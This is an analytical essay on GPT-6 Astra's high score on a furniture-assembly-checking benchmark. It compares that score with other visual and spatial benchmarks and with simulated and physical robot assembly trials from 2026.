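Time is an imperfect measure of reasoning, because faster chips produce the same amount of text in less time. Token counts avoid this problem. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and scored slightly higher. It also used fewer tokens on the company's general index, with a similar score. If the same is true of furniture assembly, GPT-6 Astra reasons less than its predecessor but more effectively.

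But GPT-5.6 Sol is not the model that scored 28%. Pastor's comparison covers models that had been among the best but gives no separate time for Claude 4.5, which may have answered quickly. It is quite possible that scores climbed in the first half of 2026 because models spent 10 or 20 minutes on each photograph, and that GPT-6 Astra then got the same benefit from fewer steps. Developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, so running one model on FAB at several settings would show how much extra reasoning affects its score.

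### General progress

The rise may reflect a general improvement in the models rather than anything specific to pictures or furniture. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146, so the top score of these models rose 20 points in less than a year.

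This overstates how fast the leading models improved, because Sonnet 4.5 was not at the top of the index when it came out. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points higher about 17 months later, which is close to the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since the first reasoning models of September 2024. General ability therefore seems to have grown at its usual pace while the furniture score nearly tripled.

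A benchmark score can rise sharply while general ability grows steadily, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay low while nearly every item is too hard, climb quickly through the middle, and flatten when only the hardest items remain.

Odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, make the idea more exact. On FAB the odds rose from 17:43 to 48:12, roughly a tenfold increase. Spread over the 20 index points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that is a factor of about 1.125 per point. A curve with two adjustable numbers will always pass through two points, so the fit proves nothing, but the curve also predicts scores for the models in between. If general ability explained the whole rise, GPT-5.6 Sol should score about 71% on FAB and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76%. Scores near those values would support the explanation. If both models scored only 50%,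 much of GPT-6 Astra's lead would have to come from something else. The predictions change little if the 28% belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, with a somewhat higher index score.

Other measures of general ability fit the result less well. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score of 61 on its index and puts Claude Fable 5.1 five points higher. Anyone who trusts that index more than Epoch's would not expect GPT-6 Astra to lead on furniture assembly, and would look for the cause in its vision or spatial reasoning. An overall score can also obscure large differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A model could be just as uneven in visual tasks.

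General progress is still the best-supported explanation, mainly because models have improved on so many other tests over the same months. It is also rather vague, since an index can rise because models see better or reason better, and it doesn't show which helped with the furniture.

### Training on manuals or similar tasks

The remaining possibility is that GPT-6 Astra was trained on similar material. IKEA's manuals are public, as are research collections such as *IKEA Manuals at Work*, and online forums contain many photographs from customers who made assembly mistakes and asked for help. All of this could be in the training data of any recent model.

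Having seen the manuals before would probably help a model only a little, because the test supplies the right manual. A model might gain more from knowing IKEA's drawing style in general, or which panels people tend to reverse. That knowledge would still be useful to a customer assembling an IKEA shelf, but less useful to someone repairing a washing machine with a manual, the kind of job Pastor hopes the skill will extend to.

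Training on the test itself would be a more serious problem. OpenAI is unlikely to have used Epoch's report to prepare GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis had already published its results for the model on 3 September, almost three weeks before the report appeared. OpenAI could have trained the model on similar tasks of its own making, since matching pictures to instructions is an obviously desirable skill. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits years of work on several stages of training but doesn't say what the tasks were. There is no direct evidence that it trained the model specifically on furniture tasks, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

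Newer models will be harder to judge on this point, because their developers have been able to read about FAB since September. Epoch could test them by building a fourth piece of furniture, preferably one that IKEA began to sell after the models finished training, and keeping the photographs private. A similar score would be good evidence that the models had learned more than the test. A sharp drop would be harder to interpret, since the fourth piece might just be more difficult. Running the November 2025 model on the same photographs would help show whether that was the reason.

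## Other tests of how models understand assembly and space

GPT-6 Astra's 80% on FAB looks surprisingly high next to other recent results, though those tests involve different tasks and most of their results come from older models. On a test that uses videos of people building IKEA furniture, the best model answered 41% of the questions correctly, while people answered 94%. On another, GPT-5.2 put furniture parts in the right place less than 5% of the time.

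### Following parts through a video

The videos come from IKEA Manuals at Work, the 2024 collection by Liu, Eyzaguirre and colleagues. It covers 36 products and also records the outlines and 3D positions of the parts. Several later tests use it.

Chetan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Flat-Pack Bench*, used 50 of these videos for 602 multiple-choice questions. The furniture has between three and 19 parts. With each question, the model gets a video and one or two still frames in which numbers and coloured outlines mark the parts. A phrase such as "top railing" can be ambiguous on symmetrical furniture, and it may lead a model to answer from what it knows about chairs in general. The questions are of four types:

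- Mating questions are about which parts connect. For example, are parts 2 and 5 connected in the finished furniture?
- Ordering questions are about sequence. In what order does the builder attach parts 3, 6 and 8 to part 1?
- Localization questions start from a moment in the video. Which part does the builder attach next after the moment in the still frame?
- Tracking questions use two still frames with different numbering. Which part in the second frame is part 4 in the first?

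Chetan and colleagues first generated questions automatically, but found that a model could answer many of them without watching the video. In one case, the still frame already showed the two parts joined. Annotators wrote the final questions by hand from templates, with instructions to avoid such shortcuts.

Guessing scores about 26%. The team tested 26 open-weight models and four closed-weight ones, and the open-weight InternVL3-78B did best with 41.0% (95% confidence interval 36% to 46%). GPT-5 scored 37.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.9%, slightly less than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

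GPT-5 trails InternVL3 mainly because of the tracking questions, which make up 43% of the total. GPT-5 got 25.7% of these right, no better than guessing, while InternVL3 got 42.0%. If the four question types counted equally, GPT-5 would lead by 42% to 40%. The ranking of the leading models therefore depends on the mix of questions, but they all do badly whatever the mix.

The models also received different amounts of video. InternVL3 got 32 frames, or about one every 11 seconds in a six-minute video, so it could easily miss the moment when someone attached a leg. GPT-5 got up to 499 frames and still couldn't track parts. Every frame was only 640 by 480 pixels, too small to show most screw holes.

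To find out how much the models relied on the video, the team tested one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without it. Its score fell from 40% to 31%, and nearly all of the loss was in tracking. Its ordering score didn't change, partly because the correct answers tended to follow a pattern in the part numbers. When the team shuffled the numbers, the ordering score fell by five points. The model had apparently answered most of the other questions from the still frames. People relied on the video much more, and their score fell from 94% to 43% without it.

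A smaller experiment from the same paper is closer to FAB. The team showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B still pictures and asked it 1,500 times whether two parts were connected as they would be in the finished furniture. The correct answer was "yes" half the time. The model was right 64% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time when the parts really were connected. The task involves no tracking, so video can't be the only difficulty. However, the model had no manual, and it belongs to a family from early 2025.

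Longer reasoning made little difference. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B to explain its answer step by step lowered its score by a point. Across three sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL models, the versions trained to reason before answering scored between two points lower and two points higher than the ordinary ones.

The team also studied 200 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Google's summaries of the model's reasoning. In 37% of them, the model had failed to match a part in the still frame to the same part in the video. In another 32%, it had lost track of a part when the camera moved or the part turned. Only 8% of the errors came from misjudging whether parts were touching. In one wrong answer, the model confused a chair's right front leg with its right back leg. Such summaries aren't fully reliable, but the result fits the poor tracking scores.

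There seem to be no published results for newer models. Chetan and colleagues' project website still lists InternVL3-78B as the best open-weight model and GPT-5 as the best closed-weight model.

### Matching drawings to what the camera shows

Unlike Flat-Pack Bench, IKEA-Bench includes the manual, which a model also needs on FAB. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) introduced this test, which has 1,623 questions based on 29 of the products in IKEA Manuals at Work. In the main task, a model sees four to eight video frames of someone carrying out a step and has to pick the matching drawing from four. The wrong drawings come from neighbouring steps, so they show mostly the same parts at a different stage.

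Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 19 models, at 65.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 59.4%. Newer models did better even at similar sizes. Three successive generations of Qwen models with seven to nine billion parameters scored 49%, 53% and 58%.

Another task, which resembles FAB more closely, tests whether a model can tell if a video clip matches a single drawing. Gemini 3 Flash was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But a mismatch here only means that the builder is on a different step, and they may have done everything correctly. Liu, Zhang and Xiao leave the detection of mistakes to future work.

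They also looked inside four open-weight models to see where the match between drawing and video fails. They started with the vision encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers. For each of 113 assembly steps, they averaged the encoder's output over the whole drawing and, separately, over the matching video frames. If the encoder represented a step in much the same way in both, then two steps with similar drawings should also have similar video. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this:

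CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table with one row of numbers for each drawing, and Y is the same for the video, both with the column averages subtracted. The double bars stand for the overall size of a table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the drawings and videos are arranged the same way, and 0 means the two arrangements are unrelated. The four encoders scored between 0.001 and 0.101. The next component, which converts the encoder's output for the language model, raised the highest value only to 0.235. Even after this conversion, the video frame most similar to a drawing, out of 2,546 frames, came from the right step at most 5% of the time.

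Liu, Zhang and Xiao conclude that the problem lies mainly in the encoder. Their further claim, that no later reasoning can recover the match if an encoder puts drawings and video in separate regions, is too strong. The same four models picked the right drawing between 39% and 58% of the time, compared with 25% from guessing, so the later layers must recover part of the match. The averaging also discards the position of each detail, which the language model can still get from the separate image tokens. The encoder clearly doesn't do the matching by itself, but it may still pass on much of what the language model needs.

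The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 write a description of each drawing, including the parts, the action and the direction of the arrows. When these descriptions replaced the drawings, the open-weight models became better at putting three consecutive steps in order, by 23.6 percentage points on average, but worse at matching steps to video, by 5.1 points. Giving the models both the descriptions and the drawings also lowered the matching score, by 3.1 points.

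A likely reason is that a sentence such as "attach the second leg to the seat" makes the order obvious but gives little information about how the half-built chair looks from the side. The descriptions also seem to distract the models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the text reduced the share of attention on the drawing from 8.1% to 3.9% and the share on the video from 5.0% to 3.3%. In three of the four models, the numbers from which the model produces its answer also became less similar to those for the drawing, though in the fourth they became more similar. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the loss of attention caused the wrong answers.

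A written description of a FAB photograph could lose the same kind of detail. If a model did badly when given descriptions instead of photographs, the cause might be missing detail rather than poor reasoning.

### Exact positions

To place a part, a robot arm needs the part's exact position and rotation, which choosing the right drawing doesn't provide. In *AssemLM*, Jing, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict both, with three numbers for each. The model receives a manual-style picture, a short instruction and the parts as point clouds, which are sets of 3D points on an object's surface.

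A prediction succeeds if the resulting shape nearly matches the correct one. The average distance from the points of each shape to the nearest points of the other must be below a fixed limit. Because the test compares shapes instead of angles, a square table leg turned by 90 degrees still counts as correct.

In the first version of the paper, from April, AssemLM succeeded on 81.0% of attempts with IKEA benches, chairs and desks that it had not seen in training. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 4.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 2.3%. Jing and colleagues write that the general models' answers were often "semantically plausible but spatially incorrect".

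This comparison favours AssemLM, which had trained on about 130,000 examples of this kind of task. But the task also requires more precision than finding a visible mistake. A model that puts the side panel of a bookcase on the correct side and the right way up, but 5 centimetres too far out, fails even though it has identified where the panel goes. All six numbers have to be close enough. If a model got each one right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get all six right only 4.7% of the time.

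Finding a reversed panel takes much less precision. The model only has to detect that the holes are near the front edge in the drawing and near the back edge in the photograph. It doesn't need the distance in millimetres, or even the size of the bookcase. A model can therefore be good at checking someone's work but useless for guiding a robot arm. Conversely, predicting where a part should go, as AssemLM does, isn't enough to find a mistake, because someone would also have to measure where the part actually is.

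Other researchers separate these skills too. *AssemState* (2026), an October study of models not specially trained for the task, tests how well they work out the furniture's structure separately from how well they predict the positions of parts. *Brick-Composer* (2026) similarly divides toy brick assembly into choosing the right brick and then working out where it goes.

### From photographs to a floor plan

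In Blueprint-Bench 2, which the company Andon Labs released in May 2026, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, doorways and relative sizes. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes on what it has learned. The test doesn't involve assembly, but unlike the tests above, it has results for GPT-6 Astra.

Software scores a plan mostly by which rooms connect. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections that appear in both the model's plan and the real one, divided by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has five connections and the model draws five, of which four are right, the two plans contain six different connections between them, so the similarity is 4/6, or 67%. Another 20% depends on how many doors each room has. The rest covers the numbers of rooms and doors, how densely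 the rooms connect, and orientation. Andon Labs then rescales the result so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, notes that no AI model is involved in the grading.

The software also accepts plans that are rotated or mirrored, so a model that swaps left and right throughout an apartment is not penalized. The same confusion would make it miss a reversed panel on FAB.

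Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 0.586, the same as the human score. Gemini 4 Argon follows with 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.497. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores have risen quickly. On the first version of the test, described in *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), most models did no better than a random plan. GPT-5.5, now listed at 0.362, was among the leaders when the second version came out. According to Andon Labs, nearly all models count the rooms well, but the weaker ones fail to work out which rooms connect.

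### How well people do

Chetan and colleagues got their figure of 94.2% by having three computer science students answer each question and taking the majority answer. All three agreed on 80% of the questions, so a typical student working alone probably scored about 90%.

The team also gave 186 of the questions to people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Their majority answers were right 72.6% of the time, while the students scored 98.9% on the same questions. The better of the two models tested on this subset, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 45.7%, which is 53 points below the students and 27 below the paid participants. The paid participants rarely all agreed, perhaps because some hurried or because the questions take a lot of concentration. A single "human baseline" can leave out large differences between people.

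The human score on Blueprint-Bench 2 is even less certain, because it covers only 12 of the 50 apartments. If scores for single apartments had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on the human average would be about plus or minus 0.13. The 12 apartments may also have been easier or harder than the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon is probably near human level at this task, but the exact tie is a coincidence. People also scored only 0.586, far from perfect, so matching them on floor plans is a quite different result from matching the students on Flat-Pack Bench.

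The main results for IKEA-Bench and AssemLM include no human scores, and neither does Epoch AI's summary of FAB, so we can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's 80% is better or worse than an ordinary customer would score. Flat-Pack Bench suggests that the answer might depend on whether the customer takes their time or rushes.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares the tests. For IKEA-Bench it gives the main matching task, and for AssemLM the test on IKEA furniture.

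| Test | What the model gets | What it has to produce | Best result | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | One photograph, the manual and tools | A verdict and the location of any mistake | 80% (GPT-6 Astra) | Perhaps 10–50% | No score given |
| Flat-Pack Bench | A video and one or two marked frames | A choice, usually from four options | 41% (InternVL3-78B) | 26% | 94% |
| IKEA-Bench | Four to eight video frames and four drawings | A choice of drawing | 65% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 25% | No score given |
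| AssemLM | 3D points, a drawing and an instruction | An exact position and rotation | 81% (AssemLM); 4.8% (GPT-5.2) | Near 0% | No score given |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | About 20 photographs | A floor plan | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 0 | 0.586 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro took three of these tests, and its results show how much performance can depend on the task. The scores are easier to compare after adjusting for guessing. If s is the score and g is the guessing baseline, (s − g) / (1 − g) is the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score that the model covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 9% of that distance on Flat-Pack Bench, 27% on Blueprint-Bench 2 and 50% on the IKEA-Bench matching task.

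The ranking of models can even change from one test to another. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every IKEA-Bench task but did no better than a random plan on Blueprint-Bench 2. "Spatial reasoning" evidently covers several skills, and a model that scores high on FAB may still lack some of them.

The answer format explains much of the contrast between FAB and AssemLM, because a model can find a visible mistake without calculating coordinates. The format can't explain the low scores on Flat-Pack Bench, because picking from four options should be easier than finding the faulty step without options, and random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right.

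The use of video better explains those scores. Many of the questions require a model to follow similar-looking parts over several minutes, in small frames and without a manual. GPT-5 did no better than guessing on tracking but got 53% of the localization questions right, which fits this explanation. On FAB, everything the model needs is in one photograph and the manual, and it can enlarge the details.

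The age of the models probably matters a lot too. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its 37.7% on Flat-Pack Bench is better compared with FAB's 28% from November 2025 than with GPT-6 Astra's 80%. On Blueprint-Bench 2, where old and new models did the same task, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models may well have improved similarly on furniture videos without anyone measuring it.

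The published results can't separate the effects of video and model age, because no model has a known score on both FAB and Flat-Pack Bench. Running GPT-6 Astra on Flat-Pack Bench would largely settle the matter. A score near 80% would mean that the low results mostly reflected older models, while a score near 40% would mean that following parts through a video is still a separate weakness. Running GPT-5 on FAB would also help, since a low score would show that it struggles with furniture even in a single photograph.

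Cost may be one reason nobody has published such a comparison. At 499 frames per question, a full run of Flat-Pack Bench involves about 300,000 frames, and Chetan and colleagues tested GPT-5 in only one of their six combinations of video and picture format to save money. Their 1,500 questions about whether two parts are connected need just one picture each, so starting with those would be much cheaper.

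## Trials in which a robot or a person builds something with an AI model

So far, skill at checking pictures has only partly carried over to physical assembly. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 80% on FAB, also tried to assemble 15 objects, most of them IKEA furniture, with a simulated robot arm. It placed every part within a centimetre of the right position for only one object. A specially trained robot has built real IKEA tables and chairs, but with magnets instead of screws.

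### Where robots stood in February 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed for Epoch AI what robots could do without human control. They sorted tasks into five categories, from "early research stage" to "production deployment", and put IKEA assembly in the lowest. To meet their definition of the task, a robot had to build something comparable to the NORDKISA dressing table, sturdy enough for normal use, in at most four times as long as an average person would take and without having trained on that product.

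The closest attempt they found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position for a simple shelf. A person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. The 2018 robot in Singapore arguably built more, but it followed a pre-programmed order.

Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. They considered this a smaller obstacle than the fact that robots rarely coped with objects and places they hadn't trained on. They also expected general models such as Gemini 3 Pro to help mainly with reasoning, such as keeping track of a long plan. By the autumn, general models were also controlling robot arms.

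### Simulated robots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests several language models on a simulated humanoid robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test, AA-Robotics-Sim, has ten tasks, which range from watering plants to finding a checkmate and moving the piece. A model first practises each task five times, in a new scene each time. It then attempts the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

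GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at the toy piano or the abacus, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts by all the models. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

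In the task most like furniture assembly, which involves a conveyor belt, the robot has to fit a part onto a cart, push it fully into place and let go. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The result is impressive for a general model, although the task involves one part and the model had practised it.

The tasks in *RoboBuilder* (Bhat, Uy and colleagues, 2026) are much closer to assembling a flat-pack kit. *RoboBuilder* gave models control of a simulated robot arm with up to four cameras. It has 280 tasks in which the arm places a single part, and 15 complete assemblies of two to nine steps. The main measure is how far the part's centre is from its correct position.

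With instructions in words, GPT-6 Astra placed 48% of the single parts within 10 millimetres and 2% within 1 millimetre. Claude Opus 5.5 placed 20% within 10 millimetres, and Gemini 4 Argon placed 27%. GPT-6 Astra's share rose to 69%, with a median error of 4.9 millimetres, when it had drawings with measurements and could write and run its own code. It used the code to calculate positions from several camera views. A 4.9-millimetre error is still too large for many furniture joints. For example, a panel that sits 5 millimetres off won't fit onto an 8-millimetre dowel if the hole is hardly wider than the dowel.

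For the complete assemblies, GPT-6 Astra had the same drawings and tools. It attached 31 of the 65 parts and finished all the steps in seven builds. But the simulator glues a part on wherever it is, as long as it touches the rest firmly enough and doesn't pass through it, so a finished build can be badly wrong. A few of the results show the range:

| Build | Parts attached | Parts within 10 mm | Average error |
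|---|---|---|---|
| MAMMUT table | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 mm |
| NILS chair | 4 of 4 | 3 | 5 mm |
| STEFAN chair | 2 of 2 | 0 | 16 mm |
| Beam | 4 of 4 | 0 | 194 mm |
| PINNIG shelf | 2 of 6 | 0 | 459 mm |
| LACK table | 0 of 9 | 0 | 576 mm |

The averages include parts that the robot never attached. The Singapore robot assembled the frame of the STEFAN chair in 2018, though here the chair has only two steps. The simulation also made the task easier by enforcing the right order of steps, letting the model return the arm to its starting position without disturbing the parts, and allowing the arm to keep holding the last part at the end. Even so, a build took 107 minutes on average, including the model's thinking time.

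RoboBuilder and FAB test for nearly opposite mistakes. If a robot puts a rectangular shelf in back to front, the shelf's centre stays in almost the same place, so RoboBuilder's distance measure would hardly change. Bhat and colleagues also measure how much the part's volume overlaps with its intended position, but a reversed shelf would fill nearly the same space. On FAB, the model typically has to find mistakes like this one. A shelf that is the right way round but 8 millimetres too far left would count against the robot in RoboBuilder but could easily go unnoticed in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra's weak results in the simulation therefore don't contradict its 80% on FAB.

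### Physical robots

Most early evidence from real robots came from demonstrations. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes many that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, including one in which the model sliced cucumbers. In the best known, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian gave the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth painting was remarkably good.

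A demonstration proves that something is possible, but people tend to post their successes, and a video of one sliced cucumber doesn't show how many attempts failed. Simonian's demonstration is more informative than most because all five paintings are visible. It still provides little evidence about assembly, because a painting can be good even if a brushstroke lands 5 millimetres off.

Trials with counted results are rarer. In October, Artificial Analysis previewed one called AA-Robotics, in which language models control physical robot arms in its lab. According to Williams, GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5.

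*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports trials on a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. In a test of selecting objects, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it worked out the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. Each attempt cost about $5. Picking up the right object is only the first part of an assembly step.

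Bhat and colleagues tried two of their assemblies, with 3D-printed parts, on a real robot arm. GPT-6 Astra couldn't assemble the beam. On the MAMMUT table, its best result in simulation, it inserted all the pegs, but not symmetrically or at the right distances from the edges. They tried each assembly once and took no exact measurements, partly because a part's position is hard to measure to the millimetre when other parts cover it.

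*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) similarly finds that the model is good at picking things up from a table but has trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It also reports a difference between simulated and real robots that matters for furniture. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra could often raise its success rate by taking more steps, but safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time made this much harder on a real robot.

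These results may already be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, reports that the leading model's relative capability rose more than ninefold between August and November, after rising 2.4-fold in the whole year before. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 account for the recent acceleration. Playground measures capability as the odds of beating an older model, π0, and the leader's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. These gains are relative to π0, so they don't mean that robots now succeed most of the time. Playground notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

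### A robot that builds IKEA furniture

The most complete trial of real furniture assembly in 2026 used a specialised model. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) took π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and trained it further on assembly. The robot has two arms mounted at a table. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the arms through 50 builds of the LACK side table and 100 of the IVAR chair to produce training examples.

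The trained robot then tried each product 15 times and completed 11 tables and six chairs. When the team added 50 simulated examples to the training for the table, the robot completed 14 out of 15. With so few attempts, the difference of three tables could easily be luck. The chair result is also rough, since six out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 20% and 64%.

Magnets at the connecting holes replaced IKEA's fasteners. The robot still had to line up the parts, but they snapped together when they were about 1 centimetre off, a much looser fit than a dowel allows. At 1.5 centimetres they came apart. In simulation, the robot built the table, the chair and a KALLAX shelf with an average success rate of 80%. When the team halved the normal tolerance in simulation, the success rate was 65%, and at a quarter of it (2.5 millimetres for small parts) the rate was 18%.

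This is substantial progress over the Berkeley robot, because this robot assembled whole products without needing a person's help during the build. But it doesn't meet Rivière and Denain's definition, because the robot trained on the same products it built, used no tools and tightened no screws. Without that extra training, π0.5 never completed any of the three products in simulation. Since the review's main complaints were about tools and transfer, it would be hard to justify raising its rating of IKEA assembly by much on this evidence.

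### Checking while the robot works

One experiment in *FurnitureVLA* bears on whether a model's ability to check assembly carries over to robot building. A long build consists of several stages, such as attaching one leg. Normally the trained model estimates its own progress to determine when the robot can start the next stage. In one version, Ma and colleagues instead had GPT-6 Astra judge from images, once a second, whether the stage was complete, while the specialised model still controlled the arms.

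| Who decides that a stage is complete (simulation) | LACK table | KALLAX shelf | IVAR chair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model's own progress estimate | 98% | 85% | 56% | 80% |
| The simulator, which knows the true state | 96% | 86% | 54% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, from images | 7% | 12% | 0% | 6% |

Some of this drop comes from the number of stages. The table has four, and one bad decision can ruin the build. If GPT-6 Astra handled each stage acceptably about half the time, it would get through all four about 7% of the time. Even with a judge that was right on 80% of stages, more than half of the builds would fail.

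Timing probably caused many of the failures too. A model's report that a leg is attached can be correct but come too early, while the gripper is still touching the leg. When the team ended each stage as soon as the part was attached, instead of waiting for the arm to move away, average success fell from 80% to 41%. FAB doesn't have this problem because it uses still photographs. The model also had about three minutes for each FAB photograph, along with the manual and a tool for enlarging details.

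Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found a milder version of the same effect in July. It had language models supervise a specialised robot model and reject movements that looked likely to fail. Newer language models were better at spotting these movements, but even with the best supervisors, the robot still did slightly worse than on its own. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the specialised model couldn't do alone.

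The same supervisor can help one robot and hurt another. Suppose a supervisor rescues half of the attempts that would have failed, but its false alarms spoil a tenth of those that would have succeeded. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time alone would drop to 86% with this supervisor, while one that succeeds 50% of the time would rise to 70%. The better the robot is alone, the fewer false alarms a supervisor can raise and still help. FAB's single percentage doesn't separate false alarms from missed mistakes, so it can't predict whether a model would be a useful supervisor.

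### What action demands beyond checking

A photograph of a finished joint shows where a panel belongs but not how to pick it up. In *FurnitureVLA*'s simulation, 35 of the 61 failed builds failed because of a bad grip, 16 because the parts didn't line up, and the rest because a part toppled or fell. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻 on a simulated test called RoboColiseum, describes a robot that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the instructions told the model to use the handles, the robot lifted the pot properly with both hands. Four leading language models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored below a specialised model on complex movements in this test, but did better at following instructions and understanding space.

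These trials measured force less than any other demand of assembly. The furniture builds used magnets or simulated glue instead of tightening, so none of them shows whether a robot can turn a screw until it holds without stripping the chipboard. Cameras can make up for a missing sense of touch more often than experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had thought that putting a key in a lock would require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did it with cameras alone, after people had guided the robot through such tasks hundreds of times. But tightening a screw may not give a visible result, as inserting or turning a key does.

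Robots also block their own view. When Ma and colleagues removed the camera behind the furniture, average success in simulation fell from 80% to 45%. Halving the width and height of the images, from 448 to 224 pixels, reduced average success to 60%. On FAB, a person has already chosen a viewpoint from which the mistake should be visible, but a robot has to find one itself. GPT-6 Astra shows some ability to do this. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that it deliberately moved the camera to see what it needed for its next action.

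To recover from an error, the model must detect that a movement has failed and then try something different. In RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without the record it succeeded in only two, and in the others it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Removing feedback about how far each movement had missed its target lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average time from 33 to 58 minutes. The trials were few, but it makes sense that memory and feedback matter more for action than for judging one photograph. The robot in *FurnitureVLA* sometimes opened its gripper and took a better hold, probably because the people who trained it had made similar corrections.

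Feedback also has to arrive quickly. If a panel slips out of a gripper 30 centimetres above the table, it lands in about a quarter of a second. The *FurnitureVLA* robot takes about ten control steps a second and can build a LACK table in about 65 seconds. According to Williams, GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement, and in RoboBuilder it took about eight minutes to place a single part. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that the model is too slow and too poor at reacting to sudden changes to take over robotics. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it quite possible that one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements.

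A common compromise is to have a slow model choose the actions while a fast one controls the motors. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a humanoid robot that GPT-6 Astra directs while a separate controller keeps it balanced. This solves balance, but the designers still have to decide how often the slow model receives new observations and what happens if it is wrong.

### People who build on a model's advice

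A model needs far fewer physical abilities to advise a person than to control a robot, because the person already has hands, a sense of touch and quick reflexes. The model can still give poor directions, as Epoch's staff found when they acted as its robot.

*Benchma(r)king* (Bridle, 2026) describes an attempt to build a chair with AI. Bridle, an artist and technologist, had studied AI at university and had recently taken up carpentry. In about 2024, while stuck in an Athens apartment with few tools and little material, Bridle wanted to see whether a model could contribute to something useful, more as a colleague than as a servant. Part of the appeal was that computers are good at optimisation. For example, a program may find an odd-looking design for a bracket that weighs a third as much and works as well. The essay includes a photograph of the result, labelled "AI Chair 1.0".

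This is a single case, and the task is quite different from the one in FAB. Unlike a flat-pack kit, which has a manual that defines correct assembly, a chair made from whatever is at hand can be good in many ways. Bridle could also use practical experience to reject or adapt bad advice that a beginner might have followed. The chair shows that someone with some carpentry skill can build furniture with a model's involvement. To find out how much the model contributed, Bridle would have had to build another chair without it, and even then the second chair would have benefited from practice on the first.

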